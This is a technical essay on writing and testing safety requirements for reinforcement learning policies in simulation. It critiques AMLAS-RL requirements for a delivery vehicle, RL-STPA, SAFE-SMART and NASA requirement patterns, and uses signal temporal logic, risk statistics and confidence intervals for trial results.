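*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents an AMLAS safety case for a system with this kind of divided control. SMIRK, a demonstrator built in a simulated environment, brakes when a car on a country road is about to hit a pedestrian. It is a Level 1 system on the SAE scale of driving automation, meaning it helps the driver with either steering or speed. The learned component only detects pedestrians. A limit on collisions with pedestrians would also cover the driver and the brakes, so the engineers need a separate requirement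 for the detector. Fan and colleagues note that developers often go further, building perception components independently of the decision and control components and relying on accuracy, precision and recall.

Even for the fully controlled vehicle, "absolute" is too strong, because the policy chooses both wheel speeds but does not control the sensors, the motors or how the goods are packed. If sensor faults alone cause a collision on 2% of missions, the policy may cause one on only about 8% of the remainder, because 0.98 × 0.92 ≈ 0.90. A policy that reaches the 0.1 limit in a simulator with perfect sensors leaves no allowance for collisions caused by the rest of the vehicle. The requirements for the system and its policy can therefore refer to the same event, but the policy needs a stricter limit.

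### Rewriting SR3 and SR2

Only SR1 is more or less clear enough for the developers to use without further translation, though Imrie and colleagues judge that all three requirements are. The other two each allow several readings, and a policy can pass under one reading and fail under another.

Taken literally, SR3 sets the probability of *not* colliding at 0.1, so the vehicle would crash on nine missions out of ten. The intended meaning is a collision probability of at most 0.1, the limit Imrie and colleagues use in their verification plan. "On any mission" is harder to interpret. It could mean a typical mission, with the starting position drawn at random, or a mission from any possible starting position, including one right beside the obstacle. Suppose 5% of missions start beside the obstacle, and the vehicle collides on 60% of those and 5% of the others. Its overall collision rate is 7.75%,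 so it meets the requirement under the first reading but fails under the second because of the 60% rate beside the obstacle.

A third reading concerns a series of missions. At a collision probability of 0.1 per mission, the chance of at least one collision in ten missions is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the operator wants at most a 10% chance of any collision in 100 missions, the limit per mission has to be about 0.001. A clearer SR3 would read:

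*On a mission drawn from the stated scenario distribution, the probability that the vehicle hits the obstacle before the mission ends shall be at most 0.1.*

Engineers who worry about the dangerous starting positions can add a second limit for those alone.

SR2 also doesn't specify whether it limits each stay in a zone or the total time across zones. A vehicle that spends 15 timesteps in each of five zones never exceeds 20 in a single stay, but its total is 75. The limit should apply to the total, because the HAZOP found that the danger is cumulative. SR2 also leaves no margin, since it permits exactly 20 timesteps and the HAZOP put the danger at "around" 20 or more.

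SR2 also doesn't specify a probability. Under a strict reading, a single mission with 21 timesteps in the zones would violate it, however many other missions went well. Imrie and colleagues instead compare the average time per mission with the limit, which is a far more lenient test. If three missions in four reach 20 timesteps and the fourth avoids the zones, the average is only 15.

A count that stops when the mission ends misses the worst case, in which the vehicle runs out of energy inside a zone. The goods then stay in the zone until someone comes for them, and that person may have to enter it too. Counting in timesteps is also a problem on a physical vehicle, because radiation damage would depend on the time in seconds. Twenty timesteps last two seconds if the controller makes 10 decisions a second, but 0.4 seconds if it makes 50.

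With U as the total time in unsafe zones, a clearer SR2 would be P(U ≥ 20) ≤ p, or in words:

*On a mission drawn from the stated scenario distribution, the probability that the vehicle's total time in unsafe zones reaches 20 timesteps shall be at most p. The total covers all zones and any time the vehicle spends stranded in one before its recovery.*

On a physical vehicle, the engineers would convert the 20 timesteps into seconds. They also have to choose p, and the example gives no basis for that choice. If the company can accept losing one load in 20, and every load that reaches the limit is lost, p is 0.05. If the zones damage the vehicle as well as the goods, the engineers need another limit on the total time in the zones over the vehicle's lifetime, because the vehicle, unlike the goods, is the same on every mission.

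### RL-STPA

A HAZOP starts from a design's functions, and traditional methods such as fault tree analysis also rely on dividing a system into parts with clear tasks. But a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into wheel speeds has no separate part for avoiding obstacles. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) proposes a hazard analysis for such policies. It adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which assumes that accidents can arise from unsafe interactions between components even when none has failed (Leveson, *STPA Handbook*). This suits a learned policy, which can cause an accident while working exactly as it learned to.

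In ordinary STPA, analysts define the losses and hazards, draw a diagram of who or what controls what, look for unsafe control actions, work out why these might occur, and derive requirements. The control diagram doesn't work for a learned policy, so Senczyszyn and colleagues divide the mission into phases rather than the controller into parts. Developers still train the policy on the whole mission, but analysts test it one phase at a time. For each phase, they ask what would happen if the policy failed to respond, responded when it should not, responded too early or too late, or stopped responding too soon. They then add disturbances such as sensor noise, delays and wind to find out when these failures occur. They use the findings to limit the conditions of use or change the training, then repeat the analysis.

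Their example is a simulated drone that delivers a package in a forest. The hazards include coming too close to an obstacle, failing to reach the destination and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. From the first hazard they derive the constraint that the drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from any obstacle. They train a policy for 20 million timesteps and divide the mission into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. In the reported tests, the drone starts at a fixed distance from an obstacle and has to reach a target on the other side. They analyse three cases in detail, with 20 runs each: a single tree without wind, a cluster of three trees without wind, and a single tree in medium wind. They also measure success at other wind speeds.

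| Test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No wind | 100% |
| No wind, three trees | 90% |
| Wind of 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| Wind of 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| Wind of 9 m/s ("medium") | 55% |
| Wind of 18 m/s ("heavy") | 40% |

These success rates measure how often the drone got past the obstacle, not how often it kept its distance. In the easiest case, with one tree and no wind, the drone succeeded on all 20 runs but still violated the 0.25-metre separation requirement that Senczyszyn and colleagues derived from the hazard. They do not state on how many runs this happened. A tester who looked only at the success rate would have missed it.

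They nevertheless conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to those it was trained in, with obstacles of constant size and wind of up to 4.5 m/s. This conclusion does not follow from their own constraint. A wind limit is a sensible output for a hazard analysis, since narrowing the operating domain can be easier than improving the policy, but it needs to be supported by a measure of separation. For the delivery vehicle, the same method might produce a rule against starting missions right next to the obstacle.

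To improve the policy, Senczyszyn and colleagues added wind to the training in stages, with 3 million timesteps at each level, and penalized flying too close to obstacles. They leave the results for future work. An earlier set of slides, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* by Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), reports that training with wind raised the success rate for getting past the tree from 55% to 95%. This result is promising but weakly documented. The slides do not give the number of runs or state whether the drone kept its distance after retraining. They also label the 55% case "heavy wind", which the later paper calls medium, and report that the drone maintained the minimum separation in the baseline case, which the paper contradicts.

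### The Quanser car

Sivakumar (2024) derived requirements for a reinforcement learning policy in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, a thesis at York University in Toronto (not the University of York). The vehicle is a Quanser QCar, a small model car for teaching and research, which has to cross a four-way junction without traffic lights in an indoor test area, with up to three other cars present. Yuan and colleagues had already trained the policy, which decides, for example, when to slow down, while a conventional controller steers the car along a fixed path. Sivakumar applied three of the six AMLAS stages to the finished system.

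The hazard analysis led to two safety goals, to prevent collisions with other vehicles and to prevent unintended acceleration. Sivakumar then derived seven requirements for the learned component:

| Requirement in Sivakumar | Content | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| ML-REQ1 | Slow down on detecting another car first in the collision area | Rule for an action |
| ML-REQ2 | Do not go first if there is another car in the collision area | Rule for an action |
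| ML-REQ3 | Do not try to go first with a lower-level policy than the other cars | Rule for an action |
| PER-REQ1 | Avoid collisions with a success rate of at least 96% | Outcome |
| PER-REQ2 | Avoid collisions at least 2% better than an existing controller | Outcome, relative to another system |
| ROB-REQ1 | Perform as expected in all situations in the operating environment | No measurable quantity |
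| ROB-REQ2 | Start to slow down on detecting another car first, whatever the other cars' level | Rule for an action |

None of them is a measure of model precision. Sivakumar says the two performance requirements concern how "accurately" the car avoids collisions, but a tester would check them by counting collisions, which requires no labels.

The action rules limit single decisions, and they are weaker than they look. ML-REQ1 applies only if the car detects the other vehicle, so a car whose sensor detects nothing would never violate it, though its collisions would count against PER-REQ1. A requirement on how reliably the car detects others, measured by a label score, would help, but the list contains none. ML-REQ3 depends on the "level" of each car, meaning how many steps ahead its policy reasons about other drivers. Testers can check compliance in an experiment because they assign the levels,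 but the car cannot because it does not know how the others will behave.

Of the two outcome requirements, PER-REQ2 sets its threshold relative to an existing system, but "2% better" is ambiguous. If the existing controller avoids collisions 94% of the time, the new one might need 96% (two percentage points more), 95.9% (2% more successes) or 94.1% (2% fewer collisions). PER-REQ1 sets its threshold at 96%, which Sivakumar does not derive from the hazard analysis. The evidence for it is Yuan and colleagues' results in four scenarios, and the cars crossed safely in all four. If each scenario was run only once, a car that avoids collisions only 80% of the time would have a 41% chance of passing them all.

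## Defining the outcome measure on simulated episodes

A policy's collision rate depends on the simulator, the starting positions and the definition of a collision. A limit such as 10% therefore means little until engineers have specified all three.

*Policy Validation*, a chapter of a textbook on decision-making algorithms, shows how much a simulation's set-up can affect the measured failure rate. It tests a policy that advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches head-on, and counts a collision if the aircraft are within 50 metres of each other when they meet. When the simulation began 40 seconds before the meeting, there were 3 collisions in 10,000 runs, a rate of 0.03%. When it began 20 seconds before, the rate was about 0.5%, because the aircraft had less time to get out of the way. The policy would therefore meet a limit of 0.1% only with the earlier start.

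### From a policy to a number

The policy, the simulator's dynamics and the scenario distribution together determine how likely each possible episode is. Write τ for an episode, meaning the whole sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Let b(s₀) be the probability that the scenario distribution produces the starting state s₀, and let T(s′ | s, a) be the probability that the simulator moves from state s to state s′ after action a. Then

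P(τ) = b(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

For continuous quantities such as positions, these are probability densities. The vehicle's policy receives 48 sensor readings instead of the state, so the simulator's model of the sensors also affects P(τ).

A function g turns each episode τ into a number. For collisions, g(τ) is 1 if the vehicle comes within 0.1 metres of the obstacle at any timestep, and 0 otherwise. For unsafe zones, g(τ) is the number of timesteps at which the vehicle is within 0.2 metres of a zone. This number varies between episodes, so *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) treats the simulator as an elaborate random number generator that produces one value per run.

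Engineers then choose a statistic M, such as the average, to summarise the distribution of g(τ), and a threshold c. The outcome measure is M[g(τ)], and the requirement is

M[g(τ)] ≤ c, where τ follows the distribution P

The evaluator draws a starting situation, lets the policy drive until the episode ends, records a number g(τ), and repeats. The chosen summary of these numbers, M, must not exceed c. For SR3, M is the average, which for zeros and ones is the share of ones, and c is 0.1. For SR1, g(τ) is 1 if the vehicle fails to arrive, and c is 0.4. A finite number of trials gives only an estimate of M[g(τ)].

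Randomness can come from the starting situation, the simulator or the policy. The vehicle's trained policy always gives the same wheel speeds for the same readings, and the only randomness Imrie and colleagues describe in their trials is the placement of the objects. If the simulator adds no noise, each starting situation leads to exactly one episode. The vehicle's collision probability is then the share of starting situations from which it collides, which depends on how the simulator draws them.

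### What engineers have to state

For the vehicle, a full definition would cover at least the following points.

| Item | In the vehicle example | Also needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario distribution | Each object at a random free position, all equally likely | Size of the area, direction the vehicle faces at the start |
| End of a trial | Arrival, collision or no energy left | How close counts as arrival |
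| Event thresholds | 0.2 for a zone, 0.1 for the obstacle | Which part of the vehicle the distance refers to |
| Timestep | One unit of energy, 250 in total | Length in seconds |
| Sensor model | Three sets of 16 range sensors | Range, noise and delay |
| Statistic | Share of trials for arrival and collision, average for time in zones | Share of trials over the limit for time in zones |

"Uniformly random" placement does not fully specify the scenario distribution, because the difficulty also depends on the size of the area. Eight zones with a radius of 0.2 metres cover about 1 square metre if they do not overlap, which is a quarter of a 2-by-2-metre area but only a sixteenth of a 4-by-4-metre one. A policy could therefore meet SR2 in the larger area and fail it in the smaller one.

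Arrival also needs a threshold. SR1 requires the vehicle to reach a destination area, but Imrie and colleagues' verification plan defines arrival as a distance of exactly zero from the goal. A vehicle that moves continuously would almost never land on that point, so the simulator presumably uses some radius. A larger radius would raise the success rate even if the driving stayed the same.

The collision threshold represents the size of the obstacle, so the definition treats the vehicle as a point. The side of a vehicle 0.2 metres wide would touch the obstacle while the vehicle's centre was still 0.2 metres away, twice the distance at which the measure registers a collision. The simulator can also miss a collision between timesteps. If the vehicle moves 0.04 metres per timestep and its closest approach is 0.099 metres, it is within the threshold for less than 0.03 metres of its path, so it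 can enter and leave between two consecutive checks.

A simulated episode can only show failures that happen before it ends. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) starts from infinite sequences of states and actions and cuts them to a fixed length where necessary. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles* (2026), episodes with two simulated walking robots end after 250 steps, or earlier if the robot leaves the region that the simulator defines as healthy. A robot that would fall at step 300 therefore counts as one that stays up. The 250-timestep limit for the vehicle is easier to defend because the vehicle runs out of energy then.

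End conditions can also make one outcome look better because another got worse. A collision ends the trial, so the vehicle stops accumulating time in unsafe zones. A vehicle that averages 22 timesteps in the zones on missions without a collision exceeds the limit of 20. If it crashed at the start of 30% of its missions, its average over all missions would fall to 15.4. Testers can prevent this by calculating zone time only for missions without a collision, or by counting every collision as a failure of SR2 too.

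### Choosing the statistic

Imrie and colleagues judge SR2 by the average time in unsafe zones. Over 500 trials with random placement, this was 15.51 timesteps per mission, and they conclude that the vehicle complies. But 500 trials at that average add up to 7,755 timesteps, which is enough for 369 trials with 21 timesteps each. Up to 74% of the trials could therefore have broken the limit. Markov's inequality gives the same ceiling:

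P(U ≥ 21) ≤ 15.51 / 21 ≈ 0.74

where U is the time in unsafe zones on one mission. It is also possible that no trial broke the limit. The average cannot settle the question, although the testers needed the time for every trial to calculate it and could have reported the share over 20 at no extra cost.

Two invented policies show how much the choice of statistic matters. The steady policy spends 15 timesteps in the zones on half of its missions and 16 on the other half. The erratic policy spends 5 timesteps there on 80% of missions, 30 on 15%, and 140 on the remaining 5%.

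| Statistic for time in unsafe zones | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Probability of more than 20 timesteps | 0% | 20% |
| 90% quantile | 16 | 30 |
| Conditional value at risk at 90% | 16 | 85 |
| Worst case | 16 | 140 |

The mean is the right choice when harm builds up over many missions in proportion to time spent in the zones. Both policies expose the vehicle to the zones for about 15,500 timesteps in 1,000 missions, so if the zones slowly damage the vehicle itself, both policies do the same damage. The goods are different on every mission, so their exposure does not build up across missions, and the mean is the wrong choice for them.

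The *probability* of exceeding a limit suits harm with a cut-off, such as a load that is lost after 20 timesteps. The 90% *quantile*, called the 90% value at risk in finance, is the smallest value that at least 90% of episodes do not exceed. Vincent and colleagues point out that a limit on a quantile is equivalent to a limit on a probability. For example, the 90% quantile is at most 20 exactly when at least 90% of missions stay within 20 timesteps. The quantile has the small advantage of showing how far a policy misses the limit. Neither measure depends on how bad the worst missions are. If the erratic policy's longest stays lasted 240 timesteps instead of 140, its 90% quantile would still be 30 and its probability of exceeding the limit would still be 20%.

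*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) does depend on them. At the 90% level, it is the average over the worst 10% of episodes. For the erratic policy, half of these episodes have 140 timesteps and half have 30, so the CVaR is 85. With the longer stays, it would be 135. This makes CVaR suitable when more exposure means more harm, for example if people have to enter the zone to retrieve the vehicle, but a few extreme episodes can dominate it. Vincent and colleagues note that no finite set of runs can give a guaranteed upper limit for a mean or a CVaR unless engineers already know a maximum for the quantity. A limit on the probability doesn't require such a maximum. The vehicle has enough energy to drive for at most 250 timesteps, which sets a maximum for driving time. However, the count should also include time spent stranded in a zone before recovery, and this has no maximum until the operator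 limits the recovery time.

The *worst case*, the largest value in a set of trials, depends on how many trials there are. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 10% chance of appearing in 100 trials and is almost certain to appear in 10,000, so the same policy tends to look worse when a team tests it more. The worst case is more useful as a target for a search. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between finding disturbances that make a system fail, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Only the last yields a number that testers can compare with a limit such as SR3's.

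A worst-case measure may also fail to distinguish between policies. The experiments with walking robots limited effort, measured by how hard the motors work. The researchers applied the limit to the average over an episode, because the highest value at any single step equalled the motors' maximum for every policy they trained. Averaging is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but it would be wrong if a single burst at full power could burn out a motor, because the worst-case measure would have correctly failed every policy.

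The statistic also determines what the simulator has to get right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a simulator of a computer network can be accurate for average throughput but inaccurate for the longest delays.

### When a requirement must hold for each class of scenario

Every statistic so far summarises all episodes together, so common scenarios can hide rare ones, such as the starts right beside the obstacle in the discussion of SR3. In *Policy Validation*, the overall measure is a weighted average: the collision probability from each starting state, multiplied by the probability of starting there. Suppose that 95% of the vehicle's missions have an easy start and end in a collision 2% of the time, while 5% have a hard start and end in a collision 40% of the time. The overall rate is

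0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.039

or 3.9%, well under the limit of 10%, although the few hard starts account for just over half of all collisions.

Uniform placement can make hard starts very rare in testing. In a 4 by 4 metre area, only about 1% of random positions are between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle, so a test with 500 random placements would include about five. Imrie and colleagues ran separate trices in which the vehicle always started within this range. It spent an average of 23.48 timesteps in unsafe zones, so it failed SR2 even by the lenient test of comparing the average with the limit.

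A separate limit for hard starts is necessary when the same people or goods face them repeatedly. If one customer's loading bay is next to the obstacle, 40% of that customer's deliveries end in a crash, even if crashes are rare elsewhere. A separate limit is also necessary when nobody knows how common hard starts will be. In the example, the overall rate reaches 10% once hard starts make up 21% of missions, which might happen if the operator rearranged a warehouse. A class of starts needs a stricter limit if its collisions do more harm, perhaps because people work near the obstacle. An overall average is enough when the mix of scenarios is known and stable and the operator bears all the losses.

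The same reasoning applies to facts that engineers do not know. Vincent and colleagues allow a simulator to draw uncertain parameters at random, along with the starting conditions. Suppose a team thinks a warehouse floor is equally likely to be smooth or rough. The vehicle collides on 18% of missions on a smooth floor and never on a rough one. Drawing the floor at random for each episode gives a collision rate of 9%, which passes. But the warehouse has only one floor, so the actual rate will be either 18% or zero. The requirement should hold for each type of floor the team considers possible.

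Engineers can divide scenarios only so finely. If each starting situation leads to exactly one episode, the collision probability from each is either 0 or 1, so a 10% limit for every starting situation would forbid collisions altogether. Testers who define scenario classes after seeing the results can also always find one that fails. The classes should therefore come from the hazard analysis, before testing begins, and depend only on features observable at the start of a mission, such as the distance to the obstacle.

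### Writing timed outcomes in signal temporal logic

Ordinary sentences about time are easy to misread, so requirements can be written in *signal temporal logic* (STL), a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. Many requirements need only two of its operators. G[a,b] means a condition holds at every moment from time a to time b, and F[a,b] means it holds at some moment in that interval.

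Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, use a delivery robot as their example. The robot has to visit region A and then region B while avoiding regions C and D. Their formula is

G[0,3](not C and not D) and F[1,2](A and F[0,1] B)

From time 0 to time 3, the robot must never be in C or D. At some moment between times 1 and 2, it must be in A, and it must then be in B within one more unit of time.

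A recorded run either satisfies a formula or violates it. STL also provides a *robustness score*, which measures how strongly the run does so. For a simple condition such as "the distance to the obstacle is at least 0.1", the score is the distance minus 0.1. "Not" reverses the sign. "And" takes the lower of the two scores, while "or" takes the higher. G takes the lowest score over the interval, and F takes the highest. The run satisfies the formula if the final score is positive and violates it if the score is negative.

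Lindemann and colleagues score six possible paths for the delivery robot. One path crosses region D and scores −0.15, another only just misses D and scores 0.01, and the other four keep well clear and score 0.25. A pass rate of five out of six would not show that one of the five nearly failed.

The scores can replace g(τ) in the definition of an outcome measure, and engineers can apply any of the statistics above to them. In another example from Lindemann and colleagues, a capacitor discharges from 5 volts through a resistor of uncertain resistance, and the voltage must be at most 1 volt from second 2 onwards. With 90% probability, the margin is at least 0.38 volts. They argue that such margins matter because systems often fail when reality differs slightly from the model, and a run that passed by 0.01 might then fail. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) apply the same approach to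 neural network controllers, like the vehicle's.

For the vehicle, SR3's event becomes G[0,250](distance to obstacle ≥ 0.1), and the score of a safe run is its closest approach minus 0.1. Negative scores are less informative because the trial ends at the first timestep within the threshold, so they show how far past the threshold the vehicle got in one timestep, not how hard it hit.

SR2 is more awkward, because G and F do not add up time. A natural attempt is

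G(in a zone → F[0,20] outside all zones)

which means that whenever the vehicle is in a zone, it must be outside all zones within 20 timesteps. This limits each stay separately, and a vehicle could satisfy it by leaving for a single timestep and going straight back in. To limit the total, engineers have to add a running count of timesteps in the zones to the recorded data and require G(count ≤ 20).

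### SAFE-SMART

*SAFE-SMART* (Sanano, An and colleagues, 2025) uses signal temporal logic (STL) to evaluate reinforcement learning policies without access to their internals. Regulators write the safety rules as STL formulas and check them on 100 recorded runs. For each rule, they report the share of runs that satisfy it, the sum of the robustness scores and the lowest score. The designers receive the results, change the reward and retrain the policy.

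In one of the two applications, the policy drives in the video game *Mario Kart*. It must keep its speed below 900 metres per minute, return to the track within 60 timesteps of leaving it, and finish a lap within 1,100 timesteps. After the first evaluation, the designers increased the penalty for leaving the track, added a penalty for speeding, and relaxed the penalty for slow laps.

| Rule | Runs satisfied, before and after | Sum of scores, before and after | Lowest score, before and after |
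|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 30%, 83% | −13, 1008 | −12, −10 |
| Stay on track | 8%, 99% | −1740, 80 | −19, −19 |
| Lap in time | 86%, 100% | 86, 100 | 0, 1 |

The share of satisfied runs rose greatly, but the lowest score for staying on track did not change. The totals for staying on track match exactly if every successful run scored 1 and every failed run scored −19 (8 − 92 × 19 = −1740 before retraining, and 99 − 19 = 80 after). If so, the score recorded only whether a run failed, as the pass rate already does, and the unchanged lowest score does not show how bad the worst failure was. The lap rule apparently worked the same way, with a score of 1 for each finished lap and 0 for each failure. A robustness score adds information only when the underlying condition is a measured quantity, such as speed, rather than a yes-or-no fact, such as "on the track".

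The track rule has the same weakness as SR2, described above. A car that spends 60 timesteps off the track, one on it, and 60 more off it before returning satisfies the rule, despite being off the track for 120 of those 121 timesteps. In the second application, a small wheeled robot that comes within 0.5 metres of an obstacle must move away within 50 timesteps. The printed formula gives the distance it must reach only as "X", so another tester could not reproduce the 67% result reported after retraining.

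Every *Mario Kart* run used the same track and conditions, and the runs differed only because the policy chooses some of its actions at random. The 99% success rate therefore applies to a single scenario. Sanano and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how well the recorded runs represent the environment, and that it may not suit rules about events that rarely or never occur in those runs.

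### Requirements in real projects

Teams outside reinforcement learning research have written many requirements of this kind. In *Exploring Requirement Specification for Software that Learns*, Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2024) analysed 770 requirements from space missions and industrial case studies that use AI components, and reduced them to 14 patterns. They also collected examples from published studies and from a NASA project on aircraft that taxi on their own. Most of the requirements they collected involve probabilities, often expressed as an accuracy, a confidence level or an average.

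One pattern requires the software to achieve an average value of some parameter, and another requires testers to verify a requirement by measuring the average over N repetitions. Both have the same problem as the test of SR2, unless the harm is proportional to the average. The review does not show how often the averages were a poor choice, because the patterns omit the details of the systems.

Two of the published examples concern TaxiNet, a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position on the runway from camera images. The aircraft must stay within a set distance of the centre line 95% of the time, and it must never leave the runway. It is sensible to set a lenient limit for the minor event and an absolute one for the serious event. But "95% of the time" could mean 95% of moments or 95% of journeys. If it means moments, an aircraft can meet the limit whether it strays too far for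 a few seconds on every journey or for the whole of every twentieth journey. Mavridou and colleagues found that the percentages for these two requirements were in separate attributes, where a reader might miss them, rather than in the text.

An extension in development will let FRET, a NASA tool that turns structured English into formal logic, handle probabilities. A requirement in the new form has six parts: a condition, the component, the word "shall", a probability, a timing and a response. For example, the aircraft shall, with a probability below 0.001, eventually turn by more than a prescribed angle. The tool will translate such sentences into a logic that software for checking probabilistic models can process. This removes much of the ambiguity in the wording, but none of the six parts specifies how to draw the starting situations. The condition can restrict the requirement to certain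 situations, such as a wet runway, but it doesn't determine how often each occurs. Two teams could therefore test the same requirement with different scenario distributions and reach opposite verdicts.

### Generating the simulator from the requirements

Deriving the requirement and the simulator from a single model is one way to keep them consistent. Liaskos, Khan and colleagues, in *Model-Driven Design and Generation of Training Simulators for Reinforcement Learning*, start from a goal model, a diagram that breaks an organisation's goals into smaller ones and finally into concrete tasks. They extend an existing notation for such diagrams with the information a simulator needs. Each task has conditions that must hold before it can begin, and several possible effects, each with a probability. Each effect raises or lowers qualities such as reputation, which combine into an overall value used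 as the reward.

In the main example, a furniture maker has to order wood at home or abroad, then build the product in-house or hire a subcontractor. Wood from abroad costs less but may arrive late or never. An attempt ends when the maker has met the main goal or when no further task is possible, for instance because the wood never came. An episode can consist of several attempts. In a second example, a heating controller sends a signal every five minutes and has four attempts per episode, so an episode covers 20 minutes.

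Software translates most of the diagram into a formal specification, the user fills in the remaining details, and a simulation engine runs it. When the learning program chooses a task, the engine checks whether the task is possible, draws one of its effects at random, and returns the new state, the reward and whether the episode is over. Standard learning programs can train on this simulation without modification. Liaskos and colleagues report that all three they tested came close to the best possible reward, but in a version of the furniture example with two attempts per episode, one program reached an average reward of 0.946 and the other two reached about 0.71.

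Such a model defines several parts of an outcome measure. Its diagram or settings specify the starting state, the end conditions and the length of an episode. Engineers can then measure the share of attempts that achieve the main goal, separately from the reward. The approach suits decisions with a few distinct steps, but the vehicle's driving would still need a physical simulator to calculate where each pair of wheel speeds takes it. The analysts also set the probabilities. If they enter a 10% chance that wood from abroad never arrives, a policy that always orders abroad will fail on at least about 10% of its simulated attempts, however reliable the real suppliers are.

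## Testing the requirement with repeated simulated trials

Even with a well-defined outcome measure, a bad policy can pass its trials if the developers have tuned it to the test, or if there are too few trials to rule out luck.

### Separate plans for developers and verifiers

In AMLAS-RL, the developers use their internal test plan to choose the best candidate policy, and a separate team then applies the hidden verification plan to it. Imrie and colleagues want the verification plan to focus on whether and when the policy fails. Hawkins and colleagues similarly ask for verification data that tests a model "to breaking point". One of their examples is a foggy, icy road on a rainy day with a vehicle approaching on the wrong side, a combination that data on normal driving is unlikely to include.

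Choosing the policy with the best test score is enough to make the developers' internal results too optimistic. Suppose the requirement is to arrive on at least 60% of missions, and developers train 20 policies that would each arrive on 58% in the long run. In a test of 1,000 trials, each policy has about an 11% chance of reaching 60% by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is 89%, and the best of the 20 will typically score about 61%. If a separate team then gives that policy 500 new trials, it has about an 80% chance of falling short. The same bias arises with a single policy if the developers test it at several points in training and stop when it first passes.

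Hawkins and colleagues want the verifiers' independence from the developers to depend on how critical the model is. At a minimum the verifiers use different data, and for more critical models they may belong to a different team or organisation. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* also requires that test data not overlap with the data used for learning. In a simulator this mostly means using different random seeds, because the same seed can reproduce the same starting positions.

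For the vehicle, hiding the plan from the developers makes little difference to most of the trials, because they can generate as many equivalent ones as they like. Training, internal testing and the main part of verification all place the objects uniformly at random in the same simulator. New trials of this kind still correct for the possibility that the selected system was lucky in internal testing, but they won't expose a weakness that internal testing missed because it rarely produced the relevant situation. Only the verifiers' extra trials near the obstacle might expose such a weakness.

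Each time a policy fails, the developers also learn more about the test plan. Once they hear that the vehicle struggles near the obstacle, they can train for exactly that, so the next verification needs new kinds of difficult trials as well as new seeds. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an unacceptable policy will pass by luck. If each verification has a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable policy, a team that submits five such policies has a 23% chance of getting at least one through.

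### The vehicle's results

The developers ran 1,000 internal trials with random placement. The verification team ran 500 more of the same kind, then 250 in which the vehicle started between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle.

| | Internal, random starts | Verification, random starts | Verification, near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| Arrived with energy left | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
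| Hit the obstacle | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle meets all three requirements with random starts, but fails SR1 (arrival on at least 60% of missions) and SR2 (at most 20 timesteps in unsafe zones) near the obstacle. They advise the team to reconsider the training, internal test and verification plans.

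The reported collision rate of 7.56% cannot be right for 1,000 trials, since 75 collisions would be 7.5% and 76 would be 7.6%. The discrepancy is too small to affect whether the system meets SR3 (a collision on at most 10% of missions), but reporting the counts would have avoided it.

About a third of the trials in each set ended in neither arrival nor collision, which means that the vehicle ran out of energy. This was a more common cause of failure than collision. Successful missions in the internal test finished with an average of 161 of the 250 energy units left, so they took about 89 timesteps on average. Many of the vehicles that ran out of energy were therefore probably stuck or wandering rather than slightly too slow. Imrie and colleagues do not report where these vehicles ended up. This information would help the developers, and it also matters for SR2 because a vehicle stuck in a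 zone could stay there for more than 100 timesteps.

### How much these trials establish

If a fraction p̂ of n independent trials succeed, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the policy's long-run rate is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The table uses Wilson's version of the formula, which is more reliable for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1.

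| Test | Arrival rate, 95% interval | Collision rate, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Internal, random starts | 57.1% to 63.2% | 6.1% to 9.4% |
| Verification, random starts | 56.5% to 65.0% | 3.7% to 7.7% |
| Verification, near the obstacle | 51.4% to 63.6% | 4.9% to 11.6% |

All three intervals for arrival include 60%, so the trials don't establish either the two passes on SR1 or the failure. The verification team observed 304 arrivals in 500 trials, but a policy that arrives on only 58% of missions would have about an 11% chance of at least that many. Near the obstacle, the policy arrived in 144 of 250 trials, and one that arrives on exactly 60% of missions would have about a 24% chance of 144 or fewer. The trials also don't show that arrival is harder from near the obstacle, because chance could easily explain a difference of 3.2 percentage points between samples of this size.

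The evidence for SR3 is stronger. With random starts, a policy with a true collision rate of 10% would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of 27 or fewer collisions in 500 trials. Near the obstacle, it would have about a 12% chance of 19 or fewer in 250 trials. Imrie and colleagues do not list SR3 among the failures near the obstacle, but those trials don't establish that the policy meets it.

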